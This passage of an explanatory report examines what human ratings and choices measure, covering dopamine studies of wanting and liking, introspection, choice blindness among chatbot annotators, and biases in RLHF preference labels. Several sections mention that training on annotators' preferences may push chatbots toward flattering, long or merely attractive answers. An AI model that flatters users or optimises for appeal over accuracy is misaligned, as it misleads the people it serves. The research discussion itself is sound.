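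Korb and colleagues had expected both drugs to lower ratings of wanting. For amisulpride, the best estimate was instead an increase of one point, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to just above 2. This may be partly because they used a fairly low dose for safety, and at still lower doses amisulpride can increase dopamine activity. They also acknowledge that their groups were too small to detect small effects.

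### Why the ratings might not have changed

If effort and facial muscles do track motivation and pleasure, someone who had seen only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the drugs did nothing. The same could happen with any feedback based on ratings, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that chatbot users give. The ratings could stay level while users' motivation to use the product rose or fell.

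The volunteers' ratings still distinguished one milk from another. Perhaps people rate each reward against the others on offer. A drug could then make every milk slightly less enjoyable, and the best one might still get a 5. If so, ratings would be good evidence of which of two things a person prefers, but poor evidence of a change in the person that affects everything they rate.

It is also possible that the ratings were right and the drugs did not change how much people wanted or enjoyed the rewards. The other results would then need another explanation. The drugs might have made squeezing more tiring, for example, although the groups had the same maximum grip strength and the drugs did not clearly reduce effort for touch. The smile muscle also tightens in response to very unpleasant things, so the volunteers on naltrexone may have been grimacing at the rewards they liked least. Korb and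 colleagues think this unlikely, because all the rewards were mild and pleasant and the groups did not differ significantly in nausea. But in a review of 84 studies, *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, Pool, Sennwald and colleagues (2016) point out that human facial muscles seem better suited to measuring dislike than pleasure.

A more basic reason to trust the ratings is that experienced utility is a feeling. Williams and Rhodes (2023), in *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*, note that if feelings are subjective by definition, no bodily measure can capture them directly. A volunteer's report that the milk was as good as ever is therefore better evidence of her experienced utility than the activity of her cheek muscle.

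Both readings could be partly right. The bodily measures might reflect "wanting" and "liking" in Berridge's sense, which need not be conscious, while the ratings reflect conscious desire and pleasure. Korb and colleagues' data fit this explanation, but side effects on effort and a chance result for smiling could also account for them.

Drugs do sometimes change ratings. Korb and colleagues mention several studies in which opioid drugs changed how much people liked or ate certain foods. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, Massaccesi, Willeit and colleagues (2022) gave 80 women morphine or a placebo, then put them through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a panel. In a similar touch task afterwards, the women on morphine gave higher ratings of wanting for the most pleasant touch, the opposite of what the researchers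 had predicted. Morphine had left the women in a worse mood after the interview, so they may have consciously wanted comfort.

### Pleasure in music

The strongest human evidence against Berridge's account comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) tested 27 people in three sessions, giving them levodopa (which the body converts into dopamine) in one, risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) in another, and a placebo in the third. They measured pleasure partly through ratings, and motivation by how much of their own money participants would pay for a song. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both pleasure and motivation, and risperidone reduced them.

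Antoni Rodríguez-Fornells, who led the research group, says in the University of Barcelona's *Dopamine modulates reward experiences elicited by music* that enjoying a piece and wanting to hear it again both depend on dopamine. A summary published by ICREA, a Catalan research institution, suggests that dopamine may have a different or additional role in people, especially with abstract rewards such as music.

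Brain scans had already linked dopamine to musical pleasure. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* (Ning, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of eight people listening to music they enjoyed. Their brains released dopamine in the caudate, part of the striatum, while they anticipated the music, and in the nucleus accumbens while they experienced it.

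Berridge could treat the dopamine in these scans as a result of the pleasure, like the dopamine that sugar releases in rats. The drug experiment is harder to explain this way because the researchers changed dopamine first. He could reply that listening to music involves constant anticipation. The build-up to a chorus is a cue for the chorus, so cues are present when listeners rate their pleasure during a song. Pool and colleagues argue that such ratings probably mix pleasure with motivation. Levodopa might have made listeners "want" the next few bars more, and they might have reported that excitement as pleasure.

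He could also point to side effects. Risperidone blocks serotonin receptors as well as dopamine receptors, and it can cause drowsiness, which might make music less enjoyable. In a trial of another drug, *Enhanced Taste Recognition Following Subacute Treatment With The Dopamine D2/D3 Receptor Agonist*, 40 volunteers took either a placebo or pramipexole, which stimulates dopamine receptors, for about two weeks. Those on pramipexole seemed to react less strongly to pleasant and unpleasant tastes, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for nausea. Side effects don't easily explain why levodopa made music more enjoyable, though.

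A third reply would be that ratings measure reported liking, which is not the same as "liking". This is true, but it would also weaken Berridge's own case, because his evidence that dopamine doesn't affect "liking" includes the normal ratings that Parkinson's patients give milkshakes.

Music may work differently from food. That matters for chatbots because a conversation is more like music than food: it unfolds over time, each part raises expectations about the next, and it meets no bodily need. If dopamine contributes to the pleasure of such experiences, wanting to continue a conversation and enjoying it may be harder to separate than the rat experiments suggest. None of these experiments tested people reading or chatting.

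### The dispute over measuring "wanting"

Some researchers doubt that human studies have measured "wanting" properly. The psychologist Remco Havermans argued in 2011 and 2012 that studies of food sometimes use almost the same measure for wanting in one experiment and for liking in another. If so, an apparent difference between the two may only reflect poor measurement. Havermans wanted researchers to show first that their measures of wanting and liking give different results in the specific conditions where the theory predicts a difference. He also thought that wanting and liking for food are so closely connected in people that researchers should stop treating them as separate influences.

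Pool and colleagues reviewed the 84 studies partly to see how common this problem was. Most studies followed the logic of the animal experiments, measuring wanting in the presence of a cue and liking during or just after the reward. But about 12% of the measures of wanting and about 12% of the measures of liking were preferences between rewards. In nearly 40% of the procedures for measuring liking, people answered during or just after a cue, such as a photograph of food, rather than when they received the reward.

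Pool and colleagues blame much of the confusion on expected pleasantness, which is the same as predicted utility. If someone asks how much you want a chocolate milk, you will probably think of how good the last one was, so your answer is a forecast based on memory. It may describe your conscious desire accurately, but "wanting" can change without the forecast changing, as it did in the rats that approached the salt lever. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues raise the same problem in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019), and add that many people may not understand the question, because the idea of wanting something independently of liking it goes against common sense.

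This could explain why ratings of wanting did not change in Korb and colleagues' experiment. The volunteers had already tried every reward, so they could answer from memory.

But a rating of wanting can reflect more than a forecast of pleasure. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people with depression and 51 healthy people to rate snacks, first from pictures and then with the food in front of them. From pictures, the people with depression rated their wanting about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, but they rated their liking no lower. The difference in wanting disappeared once the food was in front of them. Nobody had tasted the snacks at the picture stage, so the liking ratings were forecasts. If wanting ratings only expressed expected pleasantness, both ratings should have been lower.

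The group difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers classed the evidence for it as anecdotal in a Bayesian analysis. They found stronger evidence that people who reported less capacity for pleasure in daily life also gave lower ratings of wanting at the picture stage. They measured this capacity with a questionnaire that asks people to remember or imagine pleasant situations. Researchers often use the questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy things, but in this study it did not predict less enjoyment of the food itself.

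### Tests that avoid asking directly

Psychologists have tried to avoid relying on self-report by using the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with positive words and insects share the other with negative words. In another, the pairing is reversed. People who are faster in the first round supposedly associate flowers with good things more strongly. To measure "wanting", researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with labels such as "I want" and "I do not want".

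Meissner and colleagues describe several faults in the test. Participants can simplify the first round by sorting everything into good and bad, ignoring whether a picture shows a flower or an insect. Their speed depends partly on how well they use this shortcut. The test also predicts behaviour poorly. One meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.27 and another found 0.14, which correspond to about 7% and 2% of the variation between people. The versions with "I want" labels mostly gave the same results as tests of liking, even when the two should have differed.

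A newer version tries to make the key press an act of "wanting". Participants first eat salty snacks to make them thirsty. Each time they correctly press the "I want" key for a picture of a drink, they earn a little water for later, see a glass appear and hear a sound such as gurgling. In one study, heterosexual men sorted pictures of more and less attractive faces. The standard test showed a preference for attractive faces of both sexes, but the new test showed one only for women's faces. A version with the "I want" label but no water gave the same result as the standard test. In another study, smokers scored positively for smoking cues on the new test and non-smokers scored negatively, while both groups scored negatively on the test of liking.

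These results match the theory's predictions and come close to the kind of validation Havermans asked for. But some of the review's authors helped develop the new test. The test also requires thirsty participants in a laboratory, and because it compares whole categories, such as smoking and not smoking, it would be hard to use on a single chatbot answer.

### What each measure best reflects

Williams and Rhodes recommend asking people how they feel now instead of how they felt earlier, and measuring their mood before an activity as well. Someone who reports little pleasure during the activity may have been in a low mood all day.

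Pool and colleagues think a choice between rewards is more likely to reflect "wanting" than "liking". But habit and conscious expectations also influence choices, so the table lists decision utility instead of "wanting".

| Measure | What it best reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Effort for a reward after a cue | "Wanting", together with conscious desire | Also depends on how tiring the effort feels |
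| Choice between rewards | Decision utility | Doesn't show why the person chose |
| Rating of wanting before a reward | Conscious desire, often based on predicted utility | May miss changes in "wanting" |
| Rating of liking from a picture or description | Predicted utility | The person hasn't received the reward |
| Rating of liking during or just after a reward | Reported liking, the closest available measure of experienced utility | May include excitement about what comes next |
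| Rating of liking some time later | Remembered utility | People recall past feelings poorly |
| Facial muscle activity during a reward | "Liking", tentatively | Shows dislike more clearly than pleasure |
| Standard Implicit Association Test | Learned associations with good and bad | Predicts behaviour poorly |
| Version that rewards thirsty participants with water | "Wanting", tentatively | Needs a laboratory and compares only categories |

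## What people can report about their choices and feelings

Researchers and developers who want to know how much someone enjoys something mostly have to ask. How far they can trust the reply depends on what they ask about. Suppose the chatbot user sees two answers to a question about her tax return and picks one. She could report which answer she picked, why she picked it, how she feels while reading it, how she felt about the chatbot last month, or how she expects to feel about it in a month. Being wrong about one of these doesn't make her wrong about the others. She may not know that she favoured an answer because it was on the right, but still know which one she picked.

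### Why people chose

In the 1970s, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected it, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, suggest that people looked at the stockings from left to right and, as shoppers often do, held off choosing until they had seen more.

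People also credit influences that had no effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact. When students who had read the shorter version were shown the passage afterwards, they predicted much the same effect.

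This similarity supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by observing what actually caused it. If so, people will be right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

People can even reverse cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said these traits had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated the traits. Similarly, an annotator who likes a chatbot's friendly tone might rate its answer as more accurate, and then say she chose it for its accuracy.

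Nisbett and Wilson admit they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. They also accept that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. An unnoticed influence also needn't be the main cause. In one experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. A student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it could have been partly right.

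Others question how much such experiments prove. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could know exactly what she thought while deciding without knowing that the stockings' position had influenced those thoughts. According to Dewey, in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate.

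People can sometimes report how they made their choices more accurately than experts expect. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. The average was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. The 147 decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

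The researchers also showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger to infer the weights. The strangers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people knew something about their choices that strangers couldn't infer from the same record, plausibly through introspection. People were worse at reporting their method, such as whether they had weighed everything or looked at only one attribute. Between 35% and 47% described it fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

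These results are compatible with the stocking study. The people choosing homes saw the attributes that mattered listed on a screen, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People can apparently report how much they cared about a kitchen and still miss an influence they would never consider a reason. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers has no such list and must work out how the answers differ, so her reports may be less accurate than theirs.

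### How explaining a choice can change it

Asking for reasons can also change what people prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who just rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons can focus people on the wrong criteria. With jam, for example, people might give too much weight to qualities that are easy to put into words.

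A student may love a jam that experts rank last, so agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of a good choice. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured satisfaction instead. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first thought about their reasons were less satisfied with it three weeks later. The researchers caution that changing one's mind in this way isn't harmful in itself, since the new attitude may be better informed.

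Whether annotators should explain before they choose therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. When an annotator is asked which of two poems she enjoys more, explaining first may push her towards the poem whose merits are easier to name. But working through the reasons is part of judging which tax answer is correct.

### What people chose

People can be wrong about what they chose, even though remembering a choice seems easier than explaining it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some rounds, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick so that the participant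 picked up the rejected photograph instead.

Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers included swaps that people reported only afterwards. People noticed slightly more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but they missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

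People explained swapped choices with as much detail, confidence and emotion as real ones. Some mentioned features that only the face they had been handed had, so these can't have been reasons for the original choice. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed participants had not simply been afraid to say something odd was going on.

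The effect extends beyond faces. In an experiment reported in Hall (2010), researchers secretly switched jams or teas after people had chosen between them. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

All these experiments interfere with the record of a choice after the person has made it, so they give no reason to doubt which face someone pointed at. Outside the laboratory, people rarely need to check such records because, as Johansson and colleagues put it, someone who reaches for a bottle of beer seldom ends up holding a glass of milk. The original choice is therefore reliable evidence of what a person chose at that moment, but her later agreement that "this is the one I picked" is much weaker evidence if the record could be wrong.

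### What people feel now

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people are often mistaken about their present experience, even when they reflect carefully, though many philosophers have held that such mistakes are hardly possible. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger, finds none and denies it. But he thinks he is usually wrong in such cases, because his wife reads his face better than he reads his own mind. He also asks whether his readers really enjoy Christmas, and suspects that most people have a poor sense of what brings them pleasure.

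He also argues that people struggle to answer basic questions about emotions, such as whether joy always feels the same or whether they feel it in the head or the body. They also overestimate how much they see clearly. Most people think they see a wide area of their desk clearly at any moment, but if they look straight ahead and slowly bring in a playing card from the side, they are surprised by how close to the centre it must be before they can tell a jack from a queen.

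In *Introspective Insecurity*, Bayne replies that the card test relies on introspection. People discover their mistake by noticing that the card looks unclear, so the test undermines a general belief about vision but depends on reports of what they see at the time. He also distinguishes picking out an experience from classifying it. Someone can pick out a thing in the sky without recognising it as a bird. Similarly, a person may be well aware of how she feels but unsure whether she is bored, anxious or irritated, because these feelings overlap and don't fit the usual words. He also objects to generalising from hard cases, since Schwitzgebel accepts that some reports, such as those of seeing red in good light, are hard to get wrong.

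The two sides may be closer than they seem. In his *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013), Schwitzgebel says he almost agrees with the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who compares introspection to the human sense of smell. Kriegel's minimal claim is that, in normal conditions and leaving aside especially elusive experiences, people who report an experience are more likely to be having it than people who don't. Schwitzgebel points out that this guarantees little, since it would be true even if only 4% of people who reported an experience were having it, compared with 2% of everyone else.

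The way people report an experience can also affect what they report. *The empirical case against introspection* (Peels, 2016) discusses an experiment in which people signalled whether they had noticed a faint light. In later rounds, they reported 78% of the lights when they answered by blinking, 68% when they pressed a button and 58% when they spoke. Peels defends introspection by arguing that the light was very hard to see and that preparing to answer in a certain way may change what people see. But his defence covers how things look or sound, and he sets emotions aside.

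None of this work tested how well people rate their enjoyment of a chatbot's answers. But ratings usually require only fairly coarse judgments, and a user who finds one answer hilarious and another tedious is close to the obvious cases in which Schwitzgebel accepts people's reports. It would be riskier to rely on her to say whether a mild satisfaction is enjoyment or relief. Her self-image could also distort her report, as Schwitzgebel thinks his did over the dishes. For example, a user who dislikes the idea of enjoying flattery may sincerely deny that she enjoys it.

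### What people will feel and did feel

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. People usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, but they tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long it will affect them. In 1998 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or being denied tenure, which makes a post permanent. The professors expected a large difference, but academics who had already won tenure were not significantly happier than those who had been denied it.

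People make such errors partly because, when they imagine an event, they forget about everything else that will fill their days. They also underestimate how well they will adapt to a bad outcome. Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that some of the error comes from how researchers ask the question. People asked to predict how they will feel "in general" after an event may instead predict how they will feel when thinking about it. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that the error is real. The chatbot user could also fail to foresee how their tastes will change, as did the volunteers who had the same food or music every day for a week.

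People also make errors when they remember feelings. The volunteers who preferred the longer spell in cold water were averaging the pain at its worst moment and at the end, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern in 1996 among patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later judgement of the whole procedure depended on the worst moment and the last few minutes. Whether it had taken a few minutes or an hour made little difference.

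The rule predicts that people can remember a pleasant evening as worse because it went on longer. Suppose the chatbot user enjoys half an hour of conversation at a steady 80 out of 100 and then stops. On another evening she enjoys the same half hour but keeps talking for another 30 minutes, as her enjoyment gradually falls to 50. The longer evening contains more pleasure, since she still enjoys the extra time, but the rule predicts that she will remember it as a 65 and the shorter one as an 80.

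The peak-end rule works less well for longer periods. Simon Kemp and his colleagues followed students through holidays of about a week and found that happiness on the most memorable or unusual day predicted the students' overall memory of the holiday better than the peak and the end did.

People can also misremember their past attitudes as closer to what they think now. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt they had freely chosen to write it moved towards the essay's position. When the researchers asked these students what they had thought a week earlier, they described their new opinion as one they had always held.

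If feelings work the same way, the chatbot user might say in the fourth week that she never found the chatbot very funny. If she instead remembers mainly her best evening, she will rate the month too highly. A survey at the end of the month could therefore understate or overstate how much she enjoyed it, so a developer who wants to know how the first week felt should ask during that week.

### Swapping annotators' choices

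Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether choice blindness also affects people who compare chatbot answers. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 pairs of short answers from a public Anthropic dataset and clicked the better one. After half of these choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked them to write down why. In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants couldn't see the other answer or go by a label such as A or B.

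Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected, although nine of those 39 described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. The written justifications varied:

| What the justification matched | Share of swapped trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The original choice | 34.5% | Mentions details about Columbus that only the original answer contained |
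| The swapped answer | 21% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped answer contained |
| Neither in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |
| Neither, because the participant objected | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

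Language models first sorted the justifications, without information about which trials participants had detected. Wu reports that someone checked all the classifications by hand, but says that having people classify a sample independently would make the results more certain. Explicit objections are easy to spot, so the 91% figure is probably more reliable than the split between the other categories.

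### What the undetected swaps imply about labels

Wu takes the result as evidence that annotators' labels are unstable. A critic of RLHF might go further and argue as follows:

1. Annotators rarely notice when someone attributes the rejected answer to them.
2. If they don't notice, they had no real preference between the answers.
3. The labels of people with no real preference carry no information about which answer is better.
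4. Therefore most labels in preference datasets carry no information.

The experiment supports the claim that annotators rarely notice swaps, at least with this interface. Professional annotation tools often keep both answers on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot. Some participants may also have noticed without objecting, possibly including the nine who described the swap only at the end. Wu cites a study of people's pupils which suggests that people are covertly aware of some undetected swaps.

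Participants who missed the swap may still have had a preference. They could prefer an answer just by reading both and responding to the difference, but to notice the swap they also had to remember the answer they chose and compare it with the one on the new page. Many people probably do prefer cinnamon-apple jam to bitter grapefruit, or the reverse, yet participants choosing between those jams still missed at least half of the switches.

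The justifications support the same conclusion. Of the 111 undetected cases in which a justification was specific enough to trace, 69 (62%) matched the original answer. Wu interprets these matches as implicit memory of the original choice. More simply, these participants may never have reread the answer on the page, because they already knew what they wanted to write. That would explain why they missed the swap, but it wouldn't show whether their choice was well founded, since someone who had picked an answer almost at random could still remember what it said.

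Researchers can test directly whether a choice was arbitrary by showing the same person the same pair again on another day. If most people choose the same answer both times, their preferences were fairly stable, whether or not they would notice a swap. Wu lists this kind of test as future work.

Wu also found that participants' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. With about 1,000 choices, the difference is unlikely to be luck, so the labels seem to carry some information, but not much. The figure doesn't show whether individuals were inconsistent or different people had stable but conflicting views.

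Ordinary annotation also involves no swap. The software records the click before anyone writes a justification, and in Wu's experiment too, participants made their real choices before the swaps. An annotator who later accepts a false record of her choice doesn't change the label unless someone replaces it with her later answer. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, but the human experiment doesn't show whether or how often ordinary annotation produces such errors.

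Choice blindness would matter more if something corrupted the records of annotators' choices. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release. A developer who hoped to catch such errors by showing annotators their recorded choices would probably miss most of them. The check could even do harm. In experiments Wu cites, people who had accepted a swapped choice carried the false preference into later choices.

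### Why written rationales are weaker evidence than labels

If developers ask annotators for a written rationale as a check on the label, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the annotator chose carefully or that the reasons she gives are the real ones. She can know which answer she picked and still be wrong about why she picked it, as the shoppers were. She can also write a convincing rationale for a choice she never made. In Wu's experiment, the justifications for undetected swaps were indistinguishable in length and timing from the justifications for real choices.

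Rationales are still useful for checking the answers. If an annotator writes that an answer lists the steps clearly or gets a tax rate wrong, anyone can check whether she is right. Her account of her reasons is also more credible when the developer has told her which qualities to weigh, because that is closer to the situation in which people accurately reported how they chose homes.

Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. This might make their judgements of correctness more consistent. But the experiments with jams and posters are a reason for caution when the developer wants to know what people enjoy, because stating criteria first could change what they choose.

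Labels can also reflect influences that annotators don't notice, such as a preference for the answer on the right. But developers can detect such influences without relying on annotators to report them. They can show the same two answers to many people, put each answer on the right half the time, and count how often people pick it in each position. Nisbett and Wilson found an effect of position by counting which stockings shoppers chose, although every shopper they asked gave some other reason.

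## What a paid annotator's comparison or score captures

A developer pays an annotator to compare two answers to a stranger's question about a tax return, and she picks the second one. Her choice could express several things, all of which would produce the same recorded label. She may feel drawn to that answer, which would be "wanting", or she may have enjoyed reading it more, which would be "liking". She may imagine being the person who asked and expect that answer to leave her happier, which would be choosing by predicted utility. Or she may think it is the better answer by the standard in her instructions, which would be a considered judgement.

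### The argument that comparisons measure "wanting"

The experiments on rats and drug users suggest a simple argument about what annotators' choices reflect:

1. When people choose between rewards, their choices reflect "wanting" more than "liking".
2. A pairwise comparison is a choice between two rewards.
3. Therefore, pairwise comparisons reflect "wanting" more than "liking".

If this is right, RLHF trains chatbots to produce whatever attracts people, whether or not they enjoy it.

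The first premise has some support. Cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose they couldn't feel, and Pool and colleagues' review reached the same conclusion about choices between rewards. *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* (2021) models "wanting" (incentive salience) from large-scale behavioural data and sets "liking" aside, partly because "liking" is hard to measure outside a laboratory. But habits and conscious expectations also influence choices, so the premise describes a tendency at most.

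The second premise is much weaker. In the experiments, the chooser was about to get the reward. Korb and colleagues' volunteers, for example, squeezed a handgrip for milk that they then drank. An annotator has already read both answers by the time she chooses, and clicking on one doesn't give her any more of it. She didn't ask the question and won't use the answer. If she wants anything, she may want to finish the task and keep her job.

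In some projects Lambert describes, however, annotators hold a conversation and choose between two answers at every turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen answer. An annotator who is enjoying herself might pick the answer she expects to make the next turn more entertaining. Her choice is closer to those in the experiments because she gets something from it.

A defender of the argument could also make the weaker claim that an appealing answer catches the annotator's attention and so biases her choice. Incentive salience does draw attention. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) collected data on how annotators read pairs of answers before choosing the more helpful one. In one example, a user had asked for flavourings for beef patties. The annotator's attention settled on a bizarre claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and the annotator chose the answer containing that claim.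 But people also look longer at things that surprise or confuse them, so this doesn't show that the annotator "wanted" anything.

### Applying instructions

Developers usually tell annotators what to look for. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators with science or engineering degrees saw a reference answer next to the two answers they were comparing. They had to put correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers were otherwise tied. An annotator could follow these instructions perfectly without wanting or enjoying either answer.

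Other developers also ask annotators for a considered judgement. The developers of Aya, a multilingual language model, told annotators to pick the answer that followed a set of guidelines more closely, according to *Aya Model* (2024). For the evaluation in *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, annotators scored each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) and could label common failures before they said which answer they preferred.

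Some instructions leave more room for taste. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and also to use their subjective judgement. Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators fall back on their own values even when they have detailed instructions.

Annotators can also agree on how two answers differ and still disagree about which is better. In a case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people said that answer A was more cautious in its claims and that answer B was more direct, but two preferred A overall and five preferred B. They presumably differed in how much they valued caution, which is a difference in values even if none of them chose based on what they enjoyed.

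### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

Research on robots and simulated vehicles offers another way to test what comparisons express. In this field, people often compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how well the agent acted. They measure this by regret, the amount of reward that the agent's actions cost it compared with acting perfectly. When actions have predictable results,

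regret = V(start) − (R + V(end)).

R is the reward the agent collects during the clip. V(start) is the most it could have collected from its starting position until the end of the task, and V(end) is the most it can still collect from where the clip stops.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each step except the one that reaches its destination, which gains 50. From five steps away, the most it can score is 46. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the destination, losing 2 points and ending three steps away, where it can still score 48. Its regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. In another clip, it starts in the same place but takes two steps in the wrong direction, losing 2 points and ending seven steps away, where it can score only 44. Its regret is 46 − (−2 + 44) = 4. Both clips contain the same total reward, so the usual assumption predicts that people will be indifferent between them,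 whereas the regret model predicts that they will prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who watched clips of a van like this one. They scored the models with the same kind of penalty that developers use to train reward models, where lower is better. The average penalty was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These figures are equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model predicted people's choices better, although neither predicted them well.

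The result suggests that people were assessing the driving and not just adding up good and bad events. That fits a considered judgement better than "liking". But the researchers had taught participants what each event was worth and told them that the goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome, so participants had a clear standard to apply. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or the desirability of its outcome, and that training and the interface influence which they judge.

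Nobody in this experiment judged text. For two answers to the same question, the models make the same predictions if the conversation ends there and different ones if it continues. A chatbot that asks which country the user pays tax in hasn't yet told him anything useful, but it has made a correct answer more likely. An annotator who judges by regret might prefer that question to a long answer based on a guess.

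### How immediate appeal can affect a judgement

An annotator who is trying to judge quality may still respond to how an answer looks and sounds. According to Lambert, the beginning of an answer can influence the choice too much, and annotators may favour answers that are long, formatted a certain way or flattering to the user. He adds that instructions often omit problems such as flattery because developers don't think of them.

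Style can also hide mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared annotators' overall scores with the errors they had found in the same answers. Refusing to answer affected the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies affected them less than they should have. The annotators also struggled to judge individual qualities separately from their overall impression. When they saw an answer that the model had written for a different prompt, they should have marked it down for relevance but not for fluency. The students who disliked the cold teacher made a similar mistake when they found his accent irritating.

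The size of these effects is harder to determine. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a public dataset. People chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. But an answer with a list may also be better organised or more complete, so these figures don't show that the formatting caused the choice.

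The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 pairs of answers per feature and three human judges per pair. On average, the judges leaned slightly against the exaggerated versions. They chose the flattering answer about half the time, but mostly preferred the answers with more lists.

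Other evidence on length is also mixed. Bansal and colleagues found that the answers their annotators chose and rejected did not differ noticeably in average length. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators as a group tend to favour longer answers, but individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public votes between chatbots, and warns that long, confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes without being more informative. However, its voters are ordinary users, and some may not read both answers carefully.

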